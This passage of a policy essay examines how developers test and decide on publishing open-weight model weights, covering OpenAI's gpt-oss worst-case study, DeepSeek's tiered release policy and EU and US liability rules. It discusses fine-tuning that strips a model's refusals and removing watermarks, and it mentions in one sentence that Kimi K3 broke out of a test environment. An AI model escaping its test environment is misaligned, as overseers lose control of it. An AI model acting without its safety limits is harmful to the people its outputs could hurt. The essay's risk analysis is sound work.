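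A developer might instead accept that the model can write propaganda and train it to leave a statistical mark in its text that a social media platform could detect. If the developer hosts the model, it can add such marks as the text leaves its servers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave these marks out, and can remove or bypass any built into the weights. The mark would then mostly identify text from people who had no reason to hide its origin.

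## Conditions for publishing weights

No known safeguard reliably survives further training, so a developer has most of its influence over an open-weight model before it publishes the weights. It can set conditions that the model must meet and keep the weights private if the model fails. Developers have a good reason to test more strictly before publishing weights than before launching a hosted service, because they can't get published copies back but can still publish a model they wrongly withheld.

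### Testing the model an attacker would have

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated harm by reporting how often the model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this measures the model as released, while a determined attacker would modify it first. If one model refuses 99% of requests for help with a dangerous virus and another refuses 60%, the first is the better choice for a company building a chatbot, but someone who removes the refusals will prefer whichever model knows more about viruses.

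The developer therefore needs to estimate the most that anyone could get out of the weights. Suppose a model scores 10% on a test of hazardous biology because it refuses most of the questions. A copy that no longer refuses scores 55%, and a copy with extra training in biology scores 65%. The developer should base the decision to publish on the 65% score.

Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, recommend this kind of testing in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They also recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the developer materially changes the model's training data, training methods or tools.

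The result depends on how skilled an attacker the developer assumes. Z.AI and Concordia AI describe a range from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with as much money and expertise as the developer. Testing only against ordinary users would be a mistake even if they caused nearly all misuse, because a professional team can publish an altered model for ordinary users to download. They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot filter requests or exclude anyone.

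### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained, but did not release, versions of the larger model that were meant to stop refusing requests and be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the test, assumed an attacker who had technical experts, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. Because they used OpenAI's own best training methods, the test covers attackers who are nearly as skilled as OpenAI.

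According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the study was meant to determine whether attackers could raise the model to the High level of the company's Preparedness Framework, and whether publishing the model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, which is a question about marginal risk. In biology, a model at the High level gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

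For the first question, the researchers compared the retrained model with a version of o3 that does not refuse requests. OpenAI had rated o3, a closed model, below High. For the second, they compared the retrained model with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The table gives the results for biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run the last set of tests, which did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3.

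| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that textbooks often leave out | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Questions about laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long written answers | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Solving problems in experiments | Worse | Clearly better than the others |
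| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web access |

The retrained model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols, even though some of its training targeted that skill. Having it answer each question several times and taking the most common answer did not help. The model also did worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it had not reached High in either field.

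Wallace and colleagues judged that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly expand what was possible. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The researchers compared their retrained gpt-oss with other open-weight models that they had not retrained in the same way. An attacker could have improved those models too, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. This makes the answer to the second question more reassuring.

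The answer to the first question was less reassuring. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so a somewhat stronger open-weight model might have failed. OpenAI had also cut several biology-related datasets by about half before training gpt-oss, but this did not substantially change its biology scores. The study describes what attackers could do in 2025, and anyone who still has the weights can now train them with better methods.

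OpenAI had an interest in the study's outcome, and its own staff did most of the testing. The study is still a good model for other developers because it specifies the attacker, tests the altered model and includes a result that would have counted against publication.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek, whose models were the most common on the attackers' systems the FBI analysed, published a summary of its release policy on 3 December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. DeepSeek assigns a model a separate level in each area by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and with the most advanced models, which are closed.

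| Level | The model's ability in the area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the most advanced models | Analyse the risk against DeepSeek's red lines, apply strict safeguards and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the most advanced models | Meet the L2 conditions and document a sufficient safety margin |

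A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek won't accept, and the margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. Inc. Russia reports that a model belongs in L3 if it reaches the highest level in even one area, and that DeepSeek may publish L2 models in stages.

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports that every model considered for publication must be tested in all four areas without the filters DeepSeek uses on its own service. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that approval for the website or API does not automatically allow DeepSeek to publish the weights. The policy does not designate any particular model as closed, and the company says it remains committed to open weights.

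DeepSeek tests what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). For example, the company distinguishes the ability to deceive people from the tendency to do so. This distinction helps predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. It should count for much less in decisions about publishing weights, because someone who modifies the model can train the tendency into it.

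### Two invented models

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a general assistant and a programming model, and scores each from 0 to 100 in the four areas with the filters off.

| Risk area | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Assistant | Programming model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 40 | 70 | 35 (L1) | 72 (L3) |
| Chemical and biological risks | 50 | 75 | 45 (L1) | 30 (L1) |
| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 68 | 64 (L2) | 41 (L1) |
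| Loss of control | 30 | 55 | 22 (L1) | 28 (L1) |

DeepSeek's separate levels show that, of the two new models, the assistant is unusually persuasive and the programming model is exceptionally good at hacking. A company that looked only at the average score would treat both as harmless, because they score lower (about 42 and 43) than the best open-weight model (45).

The assistant needs the committee's approval because of its manipulation score. The committee might ask whether someone could use the assistant to hold thousands of conversations with voters, and what a propagandist could already do with the best open-weight model, which scores only four points lower. The committee could then approve publication, perhaps after letting outside researchers study the model for a few months.

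The programming model has to meet the strictest conditions. Suppose DeepSeek's experts decide that a score of 80 in hacking would cross the red line, and the model scores 72, eight points below it. If an attacker could add ten points with further training, the published model could cross the line within weeks. The margin has to be larger than the improvement an attacker can achieve, which OpenAI tried to measure with gpt-oss. Testing a model with its filters off does not measure that improvement, and the press accounts of DeepSeek's policy do not mention retraining models for harmful tasks.

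If the margin is too small, DeepSeek can postpone publication, publish a different version, remove the dangerous ability, or offer the programming model through its API with filters. If removing hacking ability lowers the score to 38, which would put the model in L1 in every area, DeepSeek should still retrain that version on hacking before relying on the lower score. If the score quickly returns to 70, the company has removed very little of the ability.

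### Who judges the margin

DeepSeek judges its own models through an ethics committee of at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams including security, legal affairs, products and operations. The committee invites outside experts only when it considers this necessary. The company documents the safety margin internally, so outsiders may be unable to check whether the margin was large enough or whether the committee overruled the testers.

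刘 doubts that companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with their commercial interests. DeepSeek's commercial interests could favour either publishing or withholding weights. Free weights made the company popular, but keeping its best models private would make business customers more dependent on its own service. A self-interested committee might therefore publish a dangerous model, or withhold a fairly safe one and cite safety as the reason.

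Chinese developers have also published little evidence about safety. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. The companies had published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. A policy that led DeepSeek to publish its results for each new model would be a clear improvement, even if the company still made the final decision.

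### Why a relative threshold can drift

DeepSeek's levels depend on what other companies' models can do, so a model's level can fall even if the model doesn't change. In the example, the programming model is in L3 because it scores 72 and the best closed model scores 70. If a closed competitor reaches 90 while the best open-weight model remains at 40, the programming model falls to L2. DeepSeek could then publish it without documenting a margin.

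A closed competitor is a poor baseline for measuring marginal risk, because attackers can't download it and its filters and account rules limit what they can do with it. If their best unrestricted substitute still scores 40, publishing the programming model would help them almost as much as before.

A comparison with open-weight models is easier to defend. If another company has already published a model that scores 75, attackers have something better than DeepSeek's model, so DeepSeek adds little by publishing its own. But small additions can accumulate. If several companies take turns publishing models, each four points better at hacking than the last, the best open-weight model gains 40 points over ten releases.

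Z.AI and Concordia AI warn about this kind of accumulation and advise developers to review the overall trend periodically. Their framework has a similar weakness, because it recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. If that frontier moves quickly, a model can be far behind it and still be capable of breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

A fixed red line would prevent this drift. DeepSeek's policy isn't purely relative, because its analysis for L2 models includes red lines, but the company says these rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still developing. Outsiders could check a model against a published line such as "the model can complete a 32-step attack on a defended company network without human help".

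Fixed limits can become outdated too. Z.AI and Concordia AI argue that the acceptable level of risk depends partly on how well a society can withstand attacks. If companies repaired most of the flaws that a model can exploit, publishing it would become less dangerous. The developer could then reasonably relax the limit, provided it explained what had improved. A competitor's launch of a stronger closed model would not be a good reason to do so.

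### What other Chinese developers did

Observers had expected the Chinese government to force developers to close their models since DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) noted in August that developers were still releasing open models. Developers began to restrict their releases in the autumn, when Tencent and Moonshot cut the hacking abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba withheld the weights of its flagship Qwen model.

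Ding and Anderson report that these models are also better at defensive work. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would become good enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm. Moonshot had a particular reason for caution because its earlier model, Kimi K3, had broken out of a test environment at AISI.

It is easy to confirm that Alibaba has withheld a set of weights, but much harder to confirm that Tencent has removed an ability. Ding and Anderson cite no independent test of the reductions in Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. The earlier results for Kimi K3 don't show whether Moonshot's reductions worked, because Moonshot made them in a later model.

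A convincing test would compare each model's hacking score with its score before the cuts and check whether its programming ability also fell. Only the developer is likely to have the earlier version, so outsiders could compare the model with others that are equally good at programming. They would then need to measure how much further training restores the hacking ability.

Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on attacks from the training data is a cost-effective but imperfect precaution. He is right that it costs little, but its effectiveness is doubtful because hacking and programming overlap. Until someone tests the models, the claims by Tencent and Moonshot show mainly that the companies consider hacking ability a problem.

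Z.AI instead delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. The delay gave defenders time to act and Z.AI a chance to cancel publication, but it could not make the published weights any harder to misuse.

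Alibaba's decision to withhold weights offers the strongest protection, but the company has opened another model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to TechNode's headlines for 4 December. Users who want to run a model themselves can also turn to other developers, so withholding weights is most effective if a company's closest competitors do the same.

### The dispute over open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they increased. This was reasonable at the time, but the models the agency considered were far weaker at hacking than those of late 2026.

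By July 2026 the American debate had moved on to possible action against Chinese developers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the White House could sanction them. Nvidia and Anthropic both urged the government to address specific risks instead of banning all open-weight models. In the same week, Nvidia announced a group of companies called the Open Secure AI Alliance.

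Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because users pay only for computing power. He wanted the government to control exports of advanced AI chips, prevent large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed.

A requirement that applies equally to closed and open-weight models could affect them very differently. Suppose the government forbids any release that would give the public help with a serious cyberattack. A closed model with that ability could pass if its filters stopped nearly all such requests, while an open-weight model with the same ability would fail. The risk justifies this difference, but the rule would effectively ban the strongest open-weight models until someone develops safeguards that survive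 further training.

Anthropic and Nvidia both have a financial interest in the rules for publishing weights. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with free alternatives, and Nvidia sells the processors that people need to run open-weight models. Their arguments could still be right, but a government should want evidence from people who don't stand to profit from its decision.

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, wants more open-weight releases. Its *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that leading American developers are asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The institute proposes giving this protection only to developers that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have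 to pass an independent risk evaluation.

The independent evaluation would be an improvement on DeepSeek's policy, but the schedule could undermine it. If a company has promised a model by June and the evaluators find a serious problem in May, both will be under pressure to call the risk acceptable. The law would have to let a developer miss a release date for safety reasons without losing its protection.

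The proposal's aims also conflict with each other. The institute wants American models strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives. Such models would probably exceed the best open-weight model in at least some areas, so each successful release would let attackers download a model more capable in those areas. The institute believes that some models are both strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish, but concedes that the range may be narrow.

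### What would be lost without open weights

The best argument for publishing weights is that they help research. Scientists who study how a model works internally often need its weights, which an API usually doesn't provide. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. Much of the evidence on whether safeguards survive further training comes from models that researchers could modify freely. A developer could instead give its strongest model to selected researchers under contract, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but it might then exclude its critics.

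Competition is another strong argument for publishing weights. Any company with suitable servers can sell access to a model whose weights are public, so hosts compete and the price falls towards the cost of computing, which benefits even customers who never download anything. Chinese models have gained most from this. According to the Manhattan Institute, they made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of the American ones.

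Given these figures, an American ban probably would not make open-weight models disappear. Users would probably choose Chinese models more often, which the institute considers less secure. It cites a 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. The difference matters to a company whose customers might try to abuse its chatbot, but much less to an attacker willing to retrain the model.

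Privacy matters most to organisations that can't send their data to someone else. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep patients' records in the building, whereas customers of a hosted service have to trust any promise of confidentiality it makes. A clinic with an unreliable internet connection can also keep using a local model when the connection fails.

Open weights can also reduce other countries' dependence on a few American and Chinese companies. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors commonly used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. A country that cannot afford to train its own model can download one and adapt it to its own language, and no foreign company can later cut off access to that copy.

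Shevlane objects that publishing weights may most benefit those who are already powerful. This objection is convincing for the largest models, which few organisations can afford to run. It is less convincing for small models, which a university in a country without large data centres may be able to run on its existing computers.

Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards services with less oversight. His evidence includes smuggled AI chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. This shows that people get around restrictions on things they want, but it does not measure what they do when a developer withholds weights. A hospital might keep using an older model, while a criminal who needs the newest abilities has a stronger reason to try to get around the restriction.

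Most of these benefits don't require a model with dangerous abilities. The hospital can summarise its records with a model that has no information about making nerve agents, and hosts can compete on the price of running a year-old model. A developer can therefore withhold the weights of a model with exceptional knowledge of chemical weapons without depriving the public of much, especially if it publishes a version without that knowledge.

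A condition on hacking ability is harder to set because hacking is close to programming, one of the most useful things models do. A rule that excluded every model capable of finding serious flaws in software might also exclude the best open-weight programming models. Defenders would also lose some models they can run on their own servers, such as GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face turned to during the July 2026 attack.

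## Who answers in law when a third party drops the limits

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, which took 5×10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. A modifier trains it on another 10 million tokens so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and posts the result. A host runs the altered model and sells access to it. A user has it write ransomware that shuts down a hospital. A patient whose treatment is delayed suffers a lasting injury, and the hospital loses €4 million.

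The user has committed a crime in almost any country, but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The patient and the hospital have no contract with any of the four parties, so terms of use don't help them. Two kinds of law could still apply to the developer, the modifier and the host. Regulation requires companies to take precautions, and a regulator can fine those that don't, even if no one gets hurt. Liability law makes whoever is responsible for an injury compensate the victim.

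### What the EU requires of the developer

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define the provider as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even if the model is free or the developer is outside the EU. If a developer uploads a model to a repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository.

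Providers must give documentation to companies that build products on their models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation covers the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the training data and instructions for integrating the model. A company building a medical chatbot can then find out which uses the provider forbids. But the provider's duty to share this information does not oblige the company to keep the provider's safety limits in place.

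Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from providing this documentation. To qualify, they have to publish the weights, charge nothing, and let anyone use, modify and pass on the model. A licence like Alibaba's for Qwen-VL, which restricted use by companies with more than 100 million users, would not qualify. The European Commission does let developers keep the exemption if they check users' identities or forbid seriously dangerous uses in the licence, as long as these conditions are reasonable and do not discriminate unfairly.

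The exemption does not help the developer in the example because it excludes models that pose a systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Unless the developer can rebut this presumption, it must reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and test it, including with simulated attacks.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can meet these duties. A company that signs the safety chapter commits to defining an acceptable level of risk and using it to decide whether to release a model. Its safety measures should withstand attacks such as harmful fine-tuning, taking into account how the company distributes the model. This standard is hard to meet with open weights because no known safeguard reliably survives further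 training. If the model would be dangerous without its refusals, the developer could probably meet the standard only by keeping the weights private.

Signing is voluntary, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests the chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in another way, and can expect more questions from the regulator. Meta, then a leading publisher of open weights, said in July 2025 that it would not sign.

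The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the office can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. The Commission can also request that a provider recall a model, but a recall would come too late for weights that have already been published.

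On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some concerned security, external evaluations and how models are monitored after release. An open-weights developer would have little to report about monitoring. Such requests come before any formal proceedings, so they do not show how the AI Office would treat a developer whose model someone else had altered.

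### When a modifier becomes a provider

A third party that modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's general test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator for this is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

For the model in the example, the line is 5×10²⁵ ÷ 3, or about 1.7×10²⁵ operations. The guidelines also give an approximate formula for the computation C needed to train a model with P parameters on D tokens:

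*C ≈ 6 × P × D*

The modifier trained 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, which takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. To count as a provider, the modifier would have to use nearly three million times as much compute, which means training the model on about 28 trillion tokens.

The rule measures how much training a modifier does, not how dangerous the resulting model is. Removing refusals takes little training, and adding abilities can too. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on ways to improve finished models. Most of the methods raised test scores more than five times as much training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. A modifier could therefore make a model much better at hacking, remove its refusals and still stay far below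 the rule's threshold.

The Commission has a practical reason for setting the line so high. If every modification counted, the AI Office would have to supervise insurers, students and hobbyists. When the Commission published the guidelines, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ operations, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose above that level. By contrast, Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The one-third rule is a sensible way to decide who has to write new documentation, but it is poor at identifying dangerous models.

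The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could apply the general test instead. Removing all of a capable model's refusals arguably changes its systemic risk significantly, even if it takes little computation. But the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and it specifies the one-third rule, so the AI Office is unlikely to pursue the modifier in the example.

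If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk. In the example, this would lower the threshold to about 3.3×10²⁴ operations, still more than half a million times what the modifier used.

A developer that sells fine-tuning may be responsible for its customers' versions. The Commission decides case by case whether the developer or the customer has modified the model, and control over the weights may be an important factor. When a customer only uploads examples and the developer keeps the weights, there is a good argument that the developer modified the model.

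A third party can also become a provider without changing the model. Suppose an American developer clearly prohibits distributing or using its model in the EU, but a French company builds the model into an accounting product and sells it in France. The French company then counts as the model's provider, although it may know little about how the developer trained the model.

The EU has a more direct rule for sexual images. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* describes a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on marketing AI systems that lack reasonable safety measures against creating child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies regardless of the amount of computation used. A company that built an image generator on someone else's model and left out the filters could break this rule without changing the model's weights.

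Britain's proposed Crime and Policing Bill of 2025, which Williams and colleagues cite, would similarly apply to modifiers, making it a crime to optimise a model for creating child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers can ban a model made for this purpose because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to want one. A ban on models that write exploits would also affect security companies.

### Who compensates the patient

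A breach of the AI Act would not by itself entitle the patient to compensation, and the one-third rule does not apply to liability. Liability falls under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. The patient would have to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, not that anyone was careless.

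Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as a manufacturer. Product safety rules may define what is substantial. If they don't, a change is substantial only if it increases the risk or creates a new one, and also alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. There is no minimum amount of computation, so a modification that used 6×10¹⁸ operations could qualify.

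A careful developer will foresee that people may remove the refusals, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss, and will say so in its risk assessment. The modifier could then argue that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial, which would leave the developer as the only manufacturer. A court might reject this argument because it penalises developers for being thorough, but the law's reference to the risk assessment gives the modifier some support.

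Liability also depends on whether each party acted commercially. A modifier who posts the altered model for free as a hobby is probably not liable under the directive. Free and open-source software is also exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services would struggle to claim this exemption. A host that sells the altered model under its own brand may count as a manufacturer.

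The patient would still have to show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The developer can argue that its model refused such requests when it was published. The modifier and the host cannot argue this, especially if they advertised that the refusals had been removed. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability just because a third party, such as the user, also contributed to the damage. But the patient must also convince a court that the model's defect caused the injury, and the user's crime makes that harder.

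The hospital cannot recover its €4 million under the directive, which compensates only natural persons, so it would have to prove fault under national law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

### California's derivative clause and the laws that followed

California came close to making the original developer responsible for other people's versions of a model. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, along with their "derivatives", including copies and most fine-tuned versions. The developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from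 cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Under SB 1047, someone who modified a model would have taken over the developer's duties only if the modification used at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. If the original model in the example had taken 2×10²⁶ operations to train, the bill would have covered it, and the altered version would have remained the first developer's responsibility. Before publishing the weights, that developer would have had to prepare for someone removing the refusals.

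The bill would not have made the developer liable for everything that happened later. The developer could have defended itself by showing that it took reasonable care, and a €4 million attack on one hospital would have been far too small to count as a critical harm. It also only had to be able to shut down the copies it controlled, which made the bill less impractical for open weights. But nobody knew what reasonable care required of a developer whose safeguards anyone could remove, so a cautious company might have decided not to publish at all.

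Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, and might not cover smaller models that were just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the EU's one-third rule.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has no derivative clause and does not require developers to keep other people's versions of their models safe. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when they release one, including any general restrictions on its use, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A modifier seems to be covered only if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself.

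New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on large developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 extended to some models distilled from larger ones and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's SB 53.

### Negligence and other people's crimes

Victims in the United States can also sue for negligence under state law. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, defendants remain liable despite someone else's crime if the likelihood of that crime was what made their conduct negligent. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for ransomware would find it hard to claim that such requests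 were unforeseeable.

A developer has a better defence when a third party has modified the model. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court ruled that the manufacturer was not liable, because the employer had substantially altered a machine that was safe when sold. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder without its guard, the same court held that a manufacturer may still be liable for failing to warn users about the dangers of such a change.

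By analogy, a developer might not be liable for its model's design if a modifier deliberately removed the refusals. It might be liable for failing to warn customers that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. An insurer that trained a model on its own letters could use such a warning, but a modifier who wants to remove the refusals would ignore it. The analogy is imperfect because the employer altered one machine, while a modifier can supply an altered model to thousands of people. A court might therefore expect more precautions from a developer.

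Causation is another obstacle for victims. A victim normally has to show that the injury would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the earlier invented example of marginal risk, 90 of the 120 attacks that succeeded with the best model would have succeeded with a substitute, so the chance that a given victim would have escaped injury without that model is only about 25%. If several developers publish similar models, each can argue that the attacker would have used one of the others.

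In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's death. The judge also let claims proceed against Google, which the mother accused of contributing the underlying technology. The ruling supports the idea that the supplier of a model can be liable for a product that another company builds on it, though the case did not involve a modified model. The judge decided only that the case could continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

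In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's lawsuit against American gun manufacturers because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies aided and abetted illegal sales to traffickers. A developer could cite this ruling if accused of aiding a crime merely by publishing a model that it knew some people would misuse. The ruling offers less guidance on ordinary negligence claims because the Court decided the case under a federal law that protects gun manufacturers.

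The table applies the rules to the example. The rows for the two Californian laws assume that the original model was large enough for those laws to cover.

| Rules | Developer | Modifier | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Must assess and reduce systemic risks | No provider duties below the one-third line | No provider duties for the model; a chatbot must identify itself as AI |
| EU Product Liability Directive | May be liable if it published commercially and the model was defective | May be liable if it supplied the model commercially and the change was substantial | May be liable if it sold the model under its own brand |
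| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Would have had to take reasonable care over the altered version too | No developer duties below 3×10²⁵ operations | No developer duties |
| California's SB 53 | Must publish safety information and report critical incidents | No duties at this scale | No duties |
| American negligence law | May be liable, but can blame the alteration and point to substitutes | May be liable for knowingly removing the refusals | May be liable if it knew of the danger and did nothing |

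### Duties for modifiers or for the original developer

Williams and colleagues consider whether regulators should place duties on modifiers, on the original developer, or on neither. The case for regulating modifiers is that they can undo the precautions the law requires developers to take. If a modifier has no duties, the regulator can only ask the developer to act, even when the developer did everything right. Clear duties would also help honest modifiers, who may not realise that they have weakened a model's refusals. These duties might include testing the new version, replacing any lost safeguards and reporting incidents.

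The main objection to regulating everyone who modifies a model is that there are so many of them. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety testing, but a start-up might give up or ignore the law. Some modifiers also know too little about the original model to judge the effects of their changes, particularly if they can access it only through an API. Williams and colleagues would therefore regulate a modifier only if its changes are likely to create an unacceptable risk and regulating the modifier as well as the developer would meaningfully reduce that risk.

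The original developer is easier to regulate. Leading models have few developers, and those developers have the money and expertise to test what happens when someone tampers with the weights. A law could require them to vet customers before allowing fine-tuning, monitor the training, and leave a safety margin for likely modifications. But no developer can foresee every modification, and one that is liable for all of them may forbid useful ones, such as adapting a model to a rare language.

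Many of these measures also work only while the developer controls the weights. Williams and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to prevent fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original training computation, or to carry out extra checks if they allow it. In the example, that threshold would be 5×10²⁴ operations, about 800,000 times what the modifier needed to remove the refusals.

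Governments could also leave the matter to liability law and voluntary guidance. Courts can deal with dangers that no regulator anticipated, and businesses that cause no harm avoid extra paperwork. But the threat of a lawsuit may not persuade someone who modifies a model but has no assets to take precautions, and compensation comes too late for the victims of a catastrophe.

Williams and colleagues conclude that developers will need legal duties to reduce the risks from modification, and that governments should issue guidance and be ready to regulate some modifiers too. They are right to start with developers, because no one can keep a model's weights private once they are published. Their caution about modifiers was also reasonable in early 2025, when they found surprisingly few verifiable cases of modifiers causing concrete harm. They attribute this partly to how hard it is to prove that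 a particular modification caused the damage.

If governments do regulate modifiers, they should base the rules on what a modification does rather than how much computation it takes. A law could require anyone who distributes a highly capable model to test whether it still refuses harmful requests and to disclose the result. It could also punish those who knowingly supply a version without safety limits for criminal use. Such a law would give the authorities grounds to act against modifiers they identify and give companies a reason to check the models they adopt, though it would not stop modifiers who remain anonymous.

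The host deserves more attention in this debate. In the example, only the host and the user can see the request for ransomware, and the host is an identifiable business with paying customers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* envisages safety measures by hosting platforms as well as developers for models of intermediate risk. A legal duty on hosts to filter requests to the most capable models would apply whether or not someone had altered the weights. Only users with enough hardware to run such a model themselves could avoid the filter.

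## Government control of release

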